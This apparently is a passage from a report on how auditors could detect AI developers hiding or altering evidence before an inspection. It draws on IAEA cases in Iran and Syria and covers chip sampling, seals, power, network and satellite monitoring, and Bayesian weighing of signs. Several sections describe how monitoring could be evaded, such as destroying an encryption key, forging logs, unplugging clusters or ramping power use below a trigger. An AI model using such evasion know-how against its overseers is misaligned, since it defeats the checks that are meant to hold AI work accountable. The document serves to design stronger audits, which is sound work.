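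The particles did not show where the enrichment had taken place. The IAEA's February 2004 report noted that particles enriched to 36% came almost entirely from one room, although Iran claimed never to have gone above 1.2% with centrifuges. Iran said the particles came from second-hand parts from abroad. In 2005, after obtaining samples from the supplier country, the agency concluded that the evidence on balance supported this explanation for most of the highly enriched uranium. The swipes had exposed a false statement about testing, but they were weak evidence that Iran had enriched uranium to 36% in that room.

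In September 2018, Israel's prime minister publicly described Turquzabad, a warehouse site near Tehran, as a secret nuclear store. Inspectors arrived the following February. Iran had begun emptying the site the previous summer and continued until the inspection, according to FDD's analysis of commercial satellite images. The Institute for Science and International Security (2019), an American research group, also saw containers leaving and possible signs of burning. An Iranian spokesman replied that "particles can fly anywhere" and that a private company owned the warehouse.

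The IAEA did not accept any of Iran's explanations as technically credible. Its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) assessed Turquzabad as one of three locations connected to an undeclared nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s. It concluded that the warehouse had held nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment until 2018, and that the agency did not know where these items had gone. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* stresses that the IAEA report found no evidence of a current secret programme. Iran disputed the IAEA's assessment.

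In September 2007, Israel bombed an unfinished building at Dair Alzour in Syria. Syria cleared the ruins and put up a new building there. The IAEA received information from the United States in April 2008, asked for access in early May and took samples in June. The samples contained uranium particles, which Syria said came from the Israeli missiles. The agency thought this unlikely because the particles' shape and composition did not fit uranium munitions. In 2011 it concluded that the building had very likely been a nuclear reactor, based on satellite images and other information as well as the particles.

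Syria refused further visits to the bombed site for years. The IAEA eventually took samples at three other suspect locations, and in September 2025 it reported finding many particles of processed natural uranium at one of them (Rudaw). According to Arms Control Today's *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*, Syria's new government has since declared newly discovered nuclear material, which US officials described as refined uranium ore.

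### Two sites where alteration defeated the samples

Lavizan-Shian, in Tehran, had housed a physics research centre with links to Iran's defence ministry. Satellite images showed the buildings standing in August 2003 and gone by March 2004. Iran said it had cleared the land to return it to the city. Inspectors took soil and plant samples there in June 2004, and in November the IAEA (2004) reported no sign of nuclear material. The agency added that the demolition would have made such material very hard to detect, and that it could not verify what had happened in the buildings now that they were gone.

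The inspectors later found, at a university, equipment that the centre's former head had acquired. Swipe samples taken from it in 2006 contained a few particles of natural and high-enriched uranium. Iran again attributed the particles to imported parts, and in 2008 the agency said its data did not contradict this. When the agency took up Lavizan-Shian again in 2019, it saw no value in another visit because Iran had sanitised the site so extensively (IAEA (2025)). It still concluded from other evidence in May 2025 that the site had been part of the undeclared programme, which partly resolved a question that soil sampling could not.

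Inspectors visited several buildings at Parchin, a military complex near Tehran, in 2005 and found nothing. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011) later reported information that Iran had installed a large steel chamber there for explosives tests relevant to nuclear weapons, in a building the inspectors had not visited in 2005.

The IAEA asked to see that building in early 2012, and Iran refused. From February, satellite images showed people demolishing nearby structures, moving earth and later laying asphalt. When IAEA officials entered the building in September 2015, Iranian staff took the samples while the agency monitored them. The laboratory found two particles that looked like processed natural uranium.

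The agency said two particles were too few to show a connection with nuclear material. It also said that its evidence did not support Iran's claim that the building had stored chemicals for explosives, and that the work since 2012 had seriously undermined its ability to verify anything there. FDD later argued that the Turquzabad results gave new reason to link the Parchin particles to a weapons programme, but those results could not establish what had happened in the building.

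Satellite images can therefore prove that a site was altered, and date the change to within a few weeks, without showing what was removed. Swipe samples can prove that processed uranium was present, but they seldom show when it arrived or who brought it. The agency had both kinds of evidence at Kalaye, along with an admission, while at Parchin it had excellent evidence of alteration but almost none of what preceded it.

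### What helped the inspectors

In the Dair Alzour case, dated images of three other locations that Syria would not let the IAEA visit showed landscaping and the removal of large containers shortly after the agency asked for access. An auditor makes the same comparison by building a timeline of changes around the date of notice.

Inspectors got some of their best samples from things that nobody had thought to clean. In 2003 Iran denied ever having made uranium tetrafluoride, a compound used to make centrifuge gas. In July a laboratory found traces of it in waste from other experiments, and in August Iran admitted making it. The laboratory where Iran had made it no longer existed. According to the November 2003 report, the uranium came from a stock that Iran had written off as lost during processing.

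Inspectors also learned from weighing material and comparing the result with the declaration. A cylinder of uranium gas at a Tehran laboratory was lighter than Iran had declared. Iran attributed the missing 1.9 kg to leaking valves and to summer heat of up to 55°C in the storeroom. Samples from the storeroom contained particles of the gas, which seemed to fit this explanation, but the agency judged the leak technically implausible. Iran then admitted using the missing gas in the tests at Kalaye. Residual traces can thus support a false account, and the inspectors needed engineers to estimate how much gas such a leak could release.

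The agency's centrifuge experts applied similar reasoning to Iran's whole programme. They judged that Iran could not have reached its level of technology from published information and simulations alone, without testing centrifuges with uranium gas. An AI auditor could likewise ask whether the developer's declared training runs plausibly explain a model's performance.

Return visits helped because the inspectors knew what Kalaye had looked like in March and May. They also allowed time for Iran's statements to be proved false. In early October 2003 Iranian officials said they had scrapped all of Kalaye's centrifuges, but by the end of the month they were showing the machines to inspectors at another site. But return visits only work if the government keeps letting inspectors in. Dawn's *IAEA report calls on Iran to fully cooperate, let inspections resume* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the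 agency was still urging Iran to let inspections resume fully.

These methods can also support an innocent explanation. When samples from two Iranian facilities contained undeclared depleted uranium, Iran suggested that some of it had come from imported shielding containers. The IAEA compared the particles with samples from the countries that had supplied the containers and concluded that the explanation was possible.

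But swipes don't help inspectors choose which building to visit. Baker notes that the IAEA depends partly on tips from national intelligence agencies to find undeclared sites. He also found that an older inspection system, which concentrated on declared facilities, repeatedly missed secret ones. An inspected government may have spies too, and if it learns what the inspectors suspect, it knows where to clean. Iran obtained a confidential IAEA report, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025).

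### Whether a computation leaves anything behind

Uranium sheds particles whether or not anyone keeps records, but a computation barely changes the chip it runs on. After a training run or an agent's task ends, the next job overwrites the memory, and the electricity it used has turned into heat. The remaining evidence is mostly files, and the developer usually decides which to keep.

Erasing them can also be very easy. If a developer has encrypted a disk, it can make everything on it unreadable by destroying a 32-byte key, if no other copy of the key exists. Inspectors sometimes give two hours' notice, which is too little time to scrub a uranium workshop properly, but an engineer could destroy a key within seconds of hearing about a visit.

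A few records still resemble a residual trace in some respects:

| Record | What it could show | How it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted files, old backups and crash reports | The exact contents, with dates and names | The developer can overwrite them or destroy the key |
| Usage counters inside disk drives | How long a drive has run and how much data it has written | No sign of what the data was, and the developer can swap the drive |
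| Text that a model memorised in training | That the developer trained it on a particular document | Models memorise unevenly, and the developer may present another model |
| An electricity supplier's meter | How much power the site used, and when | No sign of what the machines were doing |
| Logs kept by a cloud provider, customer or victim | When the developer's systems made contact, and sometimes what they did | Nothing about work that stayed inside the company |

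The usage counters are probably the closest equivalent to dust on a wall, because drives update them automatically and few people think about them. Suppose a developer says that a test server has been in use since last summer, but all its drives have run for only 300 hours. That is twelve and a half days, which would fit within a two-week notice period. Someone may have rebuilt the server for the auditor, or may just have replaced worn-out drives, so the auditor should ask for the repair records and the old drives.

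Memorised text is more like a particle's isotopes, since it can carry information about where the model came from. Some test writers put a unique random string in their files to help detect whether an AI model was trained on them. If a model can complete the string, it was probably trained on the files. Deleting the training data afterwards doesn't remove the string from the model. However, a model that can't complete the string may still have been trained on the files, just as a building may be contaminated even if a swipe sample finds nothing.

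The electricity meter belongs to someone else, so the developer can't easily edit its readings. These are most useful for checking large claims, such as that a building stood idle in May. An undeclared week-long job on 1,000 chips that each draw 1 kilowatt, including cooling, would add only 1% to that week's electricity use at a data centre that draws 100 megawatts, and ordinary variation could hide it.

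Records held by outsiders, such as Hugging Face's logs of the attack by OpenAI's agents, serve much the same purpose for AI inspectors as uranium particles do for the IAEA, because the developer can't erase them. But if a developer runs an evaluation on its own machines and then deletes it, the only record outside the company may be the electricity use included in its power bill.

Digital records are also easier to forge than uranium particles. A government would need uranium with the right isotopes and chemistry to plant a convincing particle, whereas an engineer can type a false log entry in a minute. An auditor should therefore trust a recovered file less than a laboratory result, unless an outsider wrote the file or holds an earlier hash of it.

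When a genuine file survives, it can be far more informative than a particle. A chat message may show who ordered a deletion, when and why. Nuclear inspectors needed this kind of evidence too. Iran had no detailed technical records of the Kalaye tests, but the man who had run the centrifuge research showed the inspectors his personal notebooks. AI researchers also keep notes, and an auditor should ask for them even if the official logs are gone.

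Baker's proposals for verifying AI treaties don't depend on traces left behind at a site. He considers mechanisms built into chips that would help inspectors check how a developer had used the chips. He says that making these mechanisms secure and affordable will take substantial research.

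## Checking data centres for altered or hidden equipment

A computation leaves few traces, but the machines that run it are large, heavy and hot. An Nvidia server with eight H100 chips weighs about 130 kg, so the servers for 10,000 chips weigh more than 160 tonnes. They draw roughly 10 megawatts (MW) of power and turn nearly all of it into heat. Moving that much equipment before an inspection takes trucks, workers and time, but a developer can unplug cables, switch off racks or lock a door within minutes.

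Most research on inspecting data centres concerns possible treaties between states. An auditor at a private developer would examine the same equipment, usually with less power to demand access.

### What an inspector would verify

An inspector would check four things, each of which someone could falsify in a different way:

- *The number and type of chips.* The developer could move chips elsewhere and leave replicas or weaker chips in their place.
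- *Their connections.* Large training runs need chips that exchange data quickly. By unplugging the cables between two halls, technicians could make one cluster of 10,000 chips look like two of 5,000.
- *Their use.* A developer could say that its chips are answering customers' questions while some of them train a new model.
- *The absence of undeclared rooms or clusters.* Extra chips could be behind a wall or in another building.

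Baker and colleagues point out that a determined cheat will choose whichever violation is hardest to detect. If inspectors caught 95% of false inventories but only 10% of hidden clusters, better inventory checks wouldn't help much.

| Method | What it checks best | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the building with its plans | Hidden rooms | Established at nuclear sites |
| Counting and testing chips | Number and type | Usable now |
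| Cameras, seals and gate monitoring | Changes between visits | Usable now, though AI sites need suitable cameras |
| Power and heat measurement | Total activity | Meters exist; identifying the work is still research |
| Network taps | Connections and use | Designs and early research |
| Timing a chip's replies | Rough location | Early prototype |
| Satellite images | Large undeclared sites | Usable now for sites above about 10 MW |
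| Supplier records | Chips missing from declarations | Partly usable now |

### Comparing the building with its plans

In *design information verification*, inspectors check a facility against the plans its operator gives them. Nuclear inspectors use this method to look for hidden rooms and piping, and they visit both during and after construction. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same at data centres.

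Once the building is finished, inspectors have to measure it. If a hall is 80 metres long outside but the rooms and walls on the plan add up to 74 metres, the operator should explain the other six. To find recent alterations, inspectors can compare the building with plans from before the notice period, ideally copies held by the builder or the local planning office.

Small clusters are hard to detect from floor area. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that 10,000 H100 chips need a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, but that 100 would fit in a 12-metre shipping container. Those 100 chips would still need about 100 kilowatts of power and a cooling system, so the inspector should follow the power cables and cooling pipes and ask about any that lead to a storeroom.

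### Counting and testing the chips

Scher and Thiergart say inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection as deployable now, but warns that it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how such a visit could work under US export controls. Before the visit, the company supplies serial numbers, a map of the racks, shipping records and the names of the staff who will accompany the inspectors. On site, the inspectors check the serial numbers of a random sample and photograph what they find.

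The staged servers in the Super Micro case show why matching serial numbers is not enough. According to Avellar and Grunewald, one defendant also impersonated an assistant from the warehouse's local law firm during the inspection. They recommend checking the identity of everyone present, looking for tampered labels and making sure the equipment works. Switching a chip on and verifying its identity by attestation is more reliable but slower.

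Inspectors also need to know how many chips should be at the site. US export records show how many chips a buyer has received over the years, but not how many are at a given site today. Inspectors can get a better baseline by taking their own inventory on an earlier visit.

Chips can also be checked remotely. Avellar and Grunewald suggest requiring owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy or similar office within 24 to 48 hours. This would help expose chips that had left the country, but an owner who had moved a chip to an undeclared room across town could easily deliver it on time.

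Timing a chip's replies has a similar limit. A trusted server sends a message to the chip and measures how long the signed reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a 5-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most 500 km away. This could show that a chip was in the wrong country, but it is too imprecise to show that it was in the wrong building.

Researchers have built a rough prototype for H100 chips, and Nvidia is developing its own version. Avellar and Grunewald warn that an owner could disguise a chip's location by manipulating network delays, and that the method can't locate chips that aren't yet installed and connected. They rate both remote methods as highly effective but new, though these ratings are judgements about export enforcement, not results from field trials.

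### How many chips to test

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, someone has altered 100 of them, and an inspector tests 300 at random. The chance that the sample includes at least one altered chip is

1 − C(9,900, 300) / C(10,000, 300) ≈ 95%

The chance falls quickly if there are fewer altered chips, or if the test sometimes fails to recognise one:

| Altered chips | Test recognises every altered chip | Test recognises 90% | Test recognises 50% |
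|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 94% | 78% |
| 50 | 78% | 75% | 53% |
| 10 | 26% | 24% | 14% |
| 1 | 3% | 2.7% | 1.5% |

With a perfect test, an inspector would need to sample about 2,600 of 10,000 chips for a 95% chance of finding at least one of ten altered chips. Finding alterations to only a few chips therefore takes many tests. But such alterations may matter less, because ten chips can't train a large model.

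As with repeated visits, the table assumes that mistakes are independent. They are not independent if a test only checks stickers, because it will miss every well-forged one, however many chips the inspector samples.

If the test wrongly flags 1% of unaltered chips, an inspector who samples 300 chips at a site with no altered chips has a 95% chance of getting at least one false alarm. Each flagged chip therefore needs a second, different test before the inspector reports an alteration.

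The chance of finding an altered chip also depends on how the inspector spreads the tests across servers. If the 100 altered chips are together in 13 servers, an inspector who opens 38 servers and tests all eight chips in each (304 chips in total) has only about a 33% chance of opening at least one of those 13. Testing one chip in each of 300 servers raises the chance of finding an altered chip to about 97%, but the inspector must open many more servers.

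As with transcripts, sampling can't find what nobody has listed, such as a cluster behind a false wall.

### Watching the site between visits

Cameras and seals can show whether someone moved or replaced equipment after an inspector counted it. Data centres already have security cameras, but the developer usually controls them. An auditor needs cameras that reveal tampering and sign their footage, so that nobody can replace it with an old recording.

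Avellar and Grunewald recommend placing each camera in view of another, so that anyone who covers one is recorded by the other. During live inspections, the auditor can ask staff to do something unexpected, such as hold up a code, because a developer might otherwise substitute AI-generated video. They also suggest adding laser scanners, as some nuclear inspectors do, so that anyone cheating would have to fool two kinds of sensor.

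The cameras that nuclear inspectors use aren't on general sale. Avellar and Grunewald found one commercial camera that seemed suitable but could not confirm that it records a time and location in its footage.

Seals on server doors and network ports are cheap, but technicians have to break them to make repairs. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips in which about 0.45% needed replacing each year. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would replace about 45 a year, or nearly one a week. The auditor should record which seals technicians broke and why, and check a few of the removed chips. A burst of repairs just after the developer learns of an inspection would be worth investigating.

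Inspectors can also monitor a data centre's gates. For 13 years, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Gate monitoring would work well for whole racks, which are hard to disguise, but less well for single chips, which someone could carry out in a bag. It also can't reveal a cluster that never leaves the building.

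### Measuring power and heat

A data centre's power use gives a rough check on how much computing it does. Baker and colleagues would look for three signs of hidden work: declared jobs that run more slowly than they should, chips that use more power than those jobs need, and an unusual pattern of power use over time.

If the site has its own generators, the electricity company's meter may not show all the power used. Measuring the cooling gives a second estimate of the power used. Suppose the declared equipment uses 10 MW and the cooling water warms by 10°C as it passes through the building. Removing 10 MW of heat takes about 240 litres of water a second. If the inspector measures 300 litres a second with the same rise in temperature, the water is removing about 12.5 MW, and the operator has to explain the other 2.5 MW.

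Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. Chips training a model together tend to calculate and exchange data in step, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Power use varies more with demand when the chips are running a model to answer customers' questions.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models whether a meter could pick out this rhythm. The meter takes 20 readings a second of

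*P*(total) = *P*(fixed overhead) + *P*(AI work)

In the model's standard set-up, the main workload uses 90% of the AI power and two smaller ones use 5% each. The model also assumes that power supplies, batteries and other equipment pass every fluctuation on to the meter unchanged. This makes the inspector's task easier than it may be in practice, since batteries can smooth out fluctuations and a developer could install more of them to do this.

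Sensors on the chips avoid some of this smoothing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites tests in which researchers hid episodes of training inside work declared as serving customers and measured the current drawn by Nvidia H200 chips. These tests are closer to what an inspector would face. But the method requires sensors inside the servers, and Baker and colleagues estimate that precise monitoring of all data-centre AI chips could take millions of devices. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less accurate, and a small workload could go undetected within its margin of error.

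### Tapping the network

Network taps, which copy the traffic passing through cables, could show an inspector which chips are connected and whether they are doing the declared work.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a tap that records traffic between a data centre and the outside world. A separate, secure cluster would repeat the recorded work and check that the same inputs give the same outputs. The tap has to handle at least 100 gigabits a second, or over 1,000 terabytes a day on a single busy link, so an inspector would want to keep short fingerprints of the traffic instead of a full copy.

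The tap must cover every link. Data can bypass it through a hidden radio or an undeclared cable, and the design relies on physical inspection to find these. Traffic on outside links also reveals little about training done entirely inside the building. Tapping the traffic between individual chips would help, but Baker and colleagues say this would require manufacturers to redesign some of their most advanced hardware. Encrypted traffic is useless to the inspector unless the developer shares the key.

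Scher and Thiergart propose the simpler approach of limiting the connections themselves. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast links to one another but a slow link to everything else. The slow link would carry enough data to send text answers to customers, but not enough for the group to join a large training run efficiently. Inspectors could check the cables without reading any of the developer's code. They would still need cameras or seals to make sure nobody added a faster link after they left.

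A short search found no published trial in which inspectors used taps or power sensors at a working AI data centre.

### Finding undeclared sites

Satellite images are most useful for finding large buildings. A site with 10,000 H100 chips usually has cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten report that a classifier trained to recognise data centres found every test site above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. At around 1 MW, the cooling units look like those on hospitals and hotels.

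High power use doesn't prove that a site is an AI data centre either, because cryptocurrency mines, smelters and chip factories also draw a lot of power day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten say that inspectors can't rule out a data centre with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if someone is hiding it, for example inside a factory.

Inspectors can also compare suppliers' delivery records with what the developer declared. Data centres need transformers, cooling units and network switches as well as chips, so inspectors can check the records for all of these. If a supplier sold equipment for 12,000 chips and the developer declares 10,000, the inspector should ask for the delivery addresses.

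These records are still incomplete worldwide. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI that link 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, but that about a million would remain unaccounted for. Inspectors also can't tell which building chips are in just from knowing who owns them.

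### Where the reports disagree

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computations but could after about five years of serious effort. States would need special monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides had checked and trusted. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about the near term, arguing that inspectors with enough physical access can often do without new technology. The difference is partly about what inspectors need to prove, since counting chips could now show where they are but not which model they are training.

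Researchers disagree more sharply about how much to rely on inspections. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections as highly effective, whereas Baker and colleagues class cameras, design checks and inspections for hidden clusters as supplements because cheats could get around them. Baker and colleagues have in mind a government determined to hide a violation, while Avellar and Grunewald consider a method useful if it makes smuggling more expensive. An auditor inspecting a private company probably faces something between these two cases, since a company has fewer ways than a government to keep its staff quiet.

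The reports also differ on which sites matter. Baker and colleagues concentrate on projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors would have to cover those too, which would greatly increase their work. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

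Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. This is sensible for new chips, but it doesn't establish what happened to those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten think the part of an agreement covering hidden sites is the most likely to become unenforceable as developers learn to do more with fewer chips.

The reports have overlapping authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent reports would be. Miles Brundage contributed to both Baker's and Harack's reports, and Aaron Scher contributed to Harack's.

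### Who inspects under existing treaties

In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari used an Uppsala University database to examine 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015.

| | Treaties between two states | Treaties between several states |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanisms with inspectors from an international organisation | 4.9% | 47.4% |
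| Bans on concealment | 7 | 0 |
| Clauses against interfering with states' own surveillance | 10 | 0 |

In 95% of the mechanisms in two-state treaties, the states inspected each other. Mutual inspection becomes difficult to organise when a treaty has many members, and states can more easily dismiss a rival's finding as political.

International inspectors used remote monitoring, such as permanent cameras and sensors, at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspected each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that an AI treaty should rely mainly on continuous monitoring and send inspectors when something looks wrong.

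A ban on concealment forbids a state from hiding things from the other side's satellites and other surveillance, and related clauses forbid it from interfering with that surveillance. Including either rule in an AI treaty with many members would be new. A private audit agreement could similarly forbid the developer from moving, covering or disconnecting equipment because an inspection is coming. An auditor who proved that someone had done so could report a breach without having to show what the equipment had been used for.

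These figures show which arrangements negotiators wrote into treaties, not which ones caught cheating. The analysis was produced at a two-day research event, and counts as small as seven and ten could reflect a few similar agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. The analysis also points to pay as a practical obstacle for any AI inspectorate. International inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

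### Why challenge inspections go unused

In a *challenge inspection*, one member of a treaty demands an inspection of a site where it suspects another member of cheating. Six of the eight AI proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include challenge inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed them since 1997, but no member had requested one by 2025.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame politics, noting that states don't use the right when the suspected violator has a powerful ally. States also have reason to hold back because they may have to reveal how their spies learned about the site. And if the inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish and the suspect looks innocent.

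The suspect may also have time to remove evidence. Under the chemical weapons treaty, a state can keep inspectors outside a site for up to 108 hours (four and a half days) after they arrive in the country, though it has to record the vehicles that leave. That is enough time to disconnect a cluster and wipe its disks, even if the racks are too heavy to remove unnoticed.

### Letting an anomaly trigger the inspection

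Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no state has to accuse another. Monitoring could draw on data about electricity, chip exports and cloud use.

Agreeing in advance on what triggers an inspection would remove one political obstacle, because the members would argue about the trigger before anyone was under suspicion. It would also make an inspection less insulting, especially if inspectors visited some sites at random as well.

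The main difficulty is deciding how sensitive to make the trigger for an inspection. If inspectors monitored 1,000 data centres with a weekly test that wrongly flagged 1% of normal sites, they would get about 520 false alarms a year. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, so an inspectorate of that size would use about a sixth of its visits on false alarms. A less sensitive trigger would cause fewer false alarms but miss more violations.

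A developer that knows the threshold for an inspection can stay below it. If a 5% jump in weekly power use triggers an inspection, the developer can increase its use by 1% a week for five weeks. As with other inspections triggered by events, the developer may also know that a visit is due before the inspectors do. Keeping some triggers secret would help, as would treating missing data as a trigger.

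An automatic trigger also can't force a government or company to admit inspectors. If one refuses, the other members have to decide whether to punish it, which brings back the political problem. The proposal is most convincing for known data centres that already have meters and have agreed to admit inspectors. An undeclared site sends no data to the monitoring network, so someone has to find it before the trigger can work.

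## Judging the signs and reporting the result

Most signs an auditor finds have more than one possible cause. A log may have a gap because someone deleted entries or because a disk filled up. Before reporting anything, the auditor has to decide how strongly the signs point to concealment and what else could explain them.

### From one sign to two

*Bayes' rule* shows how much a sign should change the auditor's mind. The auditor starts with a probability of concealment, called the *prior*. It then estimates the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times likelier the sign is if the developer is concealing something than if it isn't. The rule is simplest in terms of odds:

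odds after the sign = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Suppose an auditor starts with a 5% probability of concealment, or odds of 1 to 19, and finds a nine-hour gap in a log on 6 June, during the notice period. Gaps that long appeared in 2 of the previous 20 fortnights, so an innocent developer would have roughly a 10% chance of one. The auditor guesses that a developer with something to hide would leave such a gap 60% of the time. The gap is therefore six times as likely under concealment, which raises the odds to 6 to 19, a probability of 24%.

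The auditor then examines a test server that has supposedly been running since last year, and finds that all its accounts and files date from 6 June. The auditor puts the chance of this at 50% if there was concealment and 5% otherwise, a ratio of 10. If the two signs are independent, the auditor can multiply the odds from the first sign by 10. The odds of concealment become 60 to 19, a probability of 76%.

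Only the 10% comes from data, and even that is a small sample. The prior is a guess, and it makes a large difference:

| Prior | After the log gap | After both signs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 38% |
| 5% | 24% | 76% |
| 20% | 60% | 94% |

Nobody knows which row is right for AI developers, because there are no documented cases from which to estimate a rate. An auditor would do better to publish its likelihood ratios and the reasons for them than a single final probability, so that readers can apply their own prior.

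The absence of a suspicious sign is also evidence, and an auditor who ignores it will end up too suspicious. Suppose a developer with something to hide would leave an incriminating chat message 30% of the time. If the auditor searches the chats and finds none, the 76% falls to 69%.

### When both signs have the same innocent cause

Both signs date from 6 June, so the auditor should be wary of multiplying them together as if they were independent. Moving software from old machines to new ones, known as a *migration*, can both interrupt a log and leave a server full of new files.

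Suppose an innocent developer has a 5% chance of carrying out a migration in any fortnight, every migration produces both signs, and nothing else innocent produces a server that new. Each sign alone is as likely as before. But the chance of seeing both at an innocent developer is now 5%, not 10% × 5% = 0.5%. Under concealment it is still 60% × 50% = 30%. The ratio for the two signs together is therefore

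30% / 5% = 6

and not 60. The probability of concealment is 24%, exactly what it was after the log gap alone. The new server has added nothing.

Witnesses can cause the same error. Three engineers who repeat what their manager told them count as only one source. Before multiplying, the auditor should ask what single event could have produced all the signs.

The auditor can also look for evidence of the migration itself. A planned migration usually leaves a ticket, a message to staff and changes on machines that have nothing to do with the inspection. If the plan dates from April and the developer moved 30 servers that day, including the payroll system, both signs lose nearly all their weight and the probability returns to about 5%. If there is no trace of a migration, the innocent explanation requires two separate coincidences. A real migration that someone brought forward after the notice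 is harder to judge, and the auditor has to find out who chose the date and why.

Even a well-founded 76% probability of concealment is too low for an accusation, since about one in four accusations made at that level would be wrong. Raising it to 99% would take another independent sign that is about 31 times more likely if the site is concealing something than if it is not. A message telling an engineer to clear the transcripts before the visit would probably be enough, but another gap in a log would not.

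### Five possible findings

The auditor should give a finding for each item it examined, such as the scoring code or April's network logs. A single grade for the whole site could hide one bad item among nine sound ones.

| Finding | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| No change found | A baseline from before the notice, a match with the present state, and a check capable of detecting the changes that matter |
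| Change explained | Proof of a change, and a reason that the auditor has confirmed from records that predate the notice or that the developer doesn't control |
| Change unexplained | Proof of a change, and either no reason or one that the auditor could not confirm |
| Concealment established | Proof of a change, proof that whoever made it knew about the inspection, and direct evidence of their purpose |
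| Unable to determine | A specific lack of access, records, baseline or time that ruled out the other findings |

A finding of "no change found" is only as reliable as the check, so the auditor should state the smallest change it would probably have noticed. A change reported as "change explained" may still be harmful. For example, a routine deletion may have destroyed the only record of an incident.

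A developer with poor records will receive many findings of "change unexplained" without having hidden anything. Readers will be tempted to treat these findings as veiled accusations, so the auditor should list the innocent causes it could not rule out. If the developer has as many unexplained changes a year later, the report can fairly criticise its record-keeping.

Direct evidence of purpose could be a message, an admission or a staged object, such as a replica server with another machine's serial number. Inspectors should also state in the finding who was responsible. An engineer who panics and deletes a chat has concealed something, but the deletion doesn't show that the company ordered it.

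An inspection report must keep "unable to determine" separate from "no change found", because otherwise a developer could get a clean result by refusing access. Evaluators sometimes withhold judgement. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a list of its past assessments, records that Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. An auditor that withholds judgement should say what it lacked, so that readers can tell whether the developer refused access or the test was too limited.

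### Testing the developer's reply

The developer should have a chance to answer before publication, partly because the auditor may be wrong. But a developer that has seen all the evidence can fit an explanation to it, so it is better to ask an open question first, such as "What happened to this server in June?", and to withhold one detail of the evidence.

Suppose the auditor mentions the new files but not the gap in the log. The developer replies that it replaced failing disks on 6 June and that logging stopped from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. The developer has accounted for the gap without knowing that the auditor had found it. This is good evidence for its explanation.

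The auditor then writes down what else should be true if the reply is correct, and checks. There should be error reports from before 1 June, when the developer learned of the inspection. The supplier should have a delivery record, and the old disks may still be in a cupboard. A ticket written on 7 June is much weaker evidence, because someone inventing the story would have written one too.

A developer's story can change without anyone lying, because the first answer often comes from a manager or lawyer who wasn't there, and the engineer who was may correct it. The auditor should still record each version with its date, and give less weight to an explanation that changes every time new evidence appears. If the developer will show its proof only on site, the auditor can inspect it there and say so in the report. The report should include the developer's final reply next to the finding.

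### What OpenAI's agreements let assessors conclude

An auditor can weigh only the evidence it is allowed to see, and only some of that may reach the public. OpenAI's agreements with four outside organisations, announced on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, show how access terms affect both. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access".

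| Assessor | What it will examine | A limit on its conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI selects the staff it may speak to |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | The first phase covers one run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
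| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

All four are studying models and safeguards, not whether OpenAI altered anything before they arrived. The newsletter thezvi points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The same terms would cause several problems in a search for alterations.

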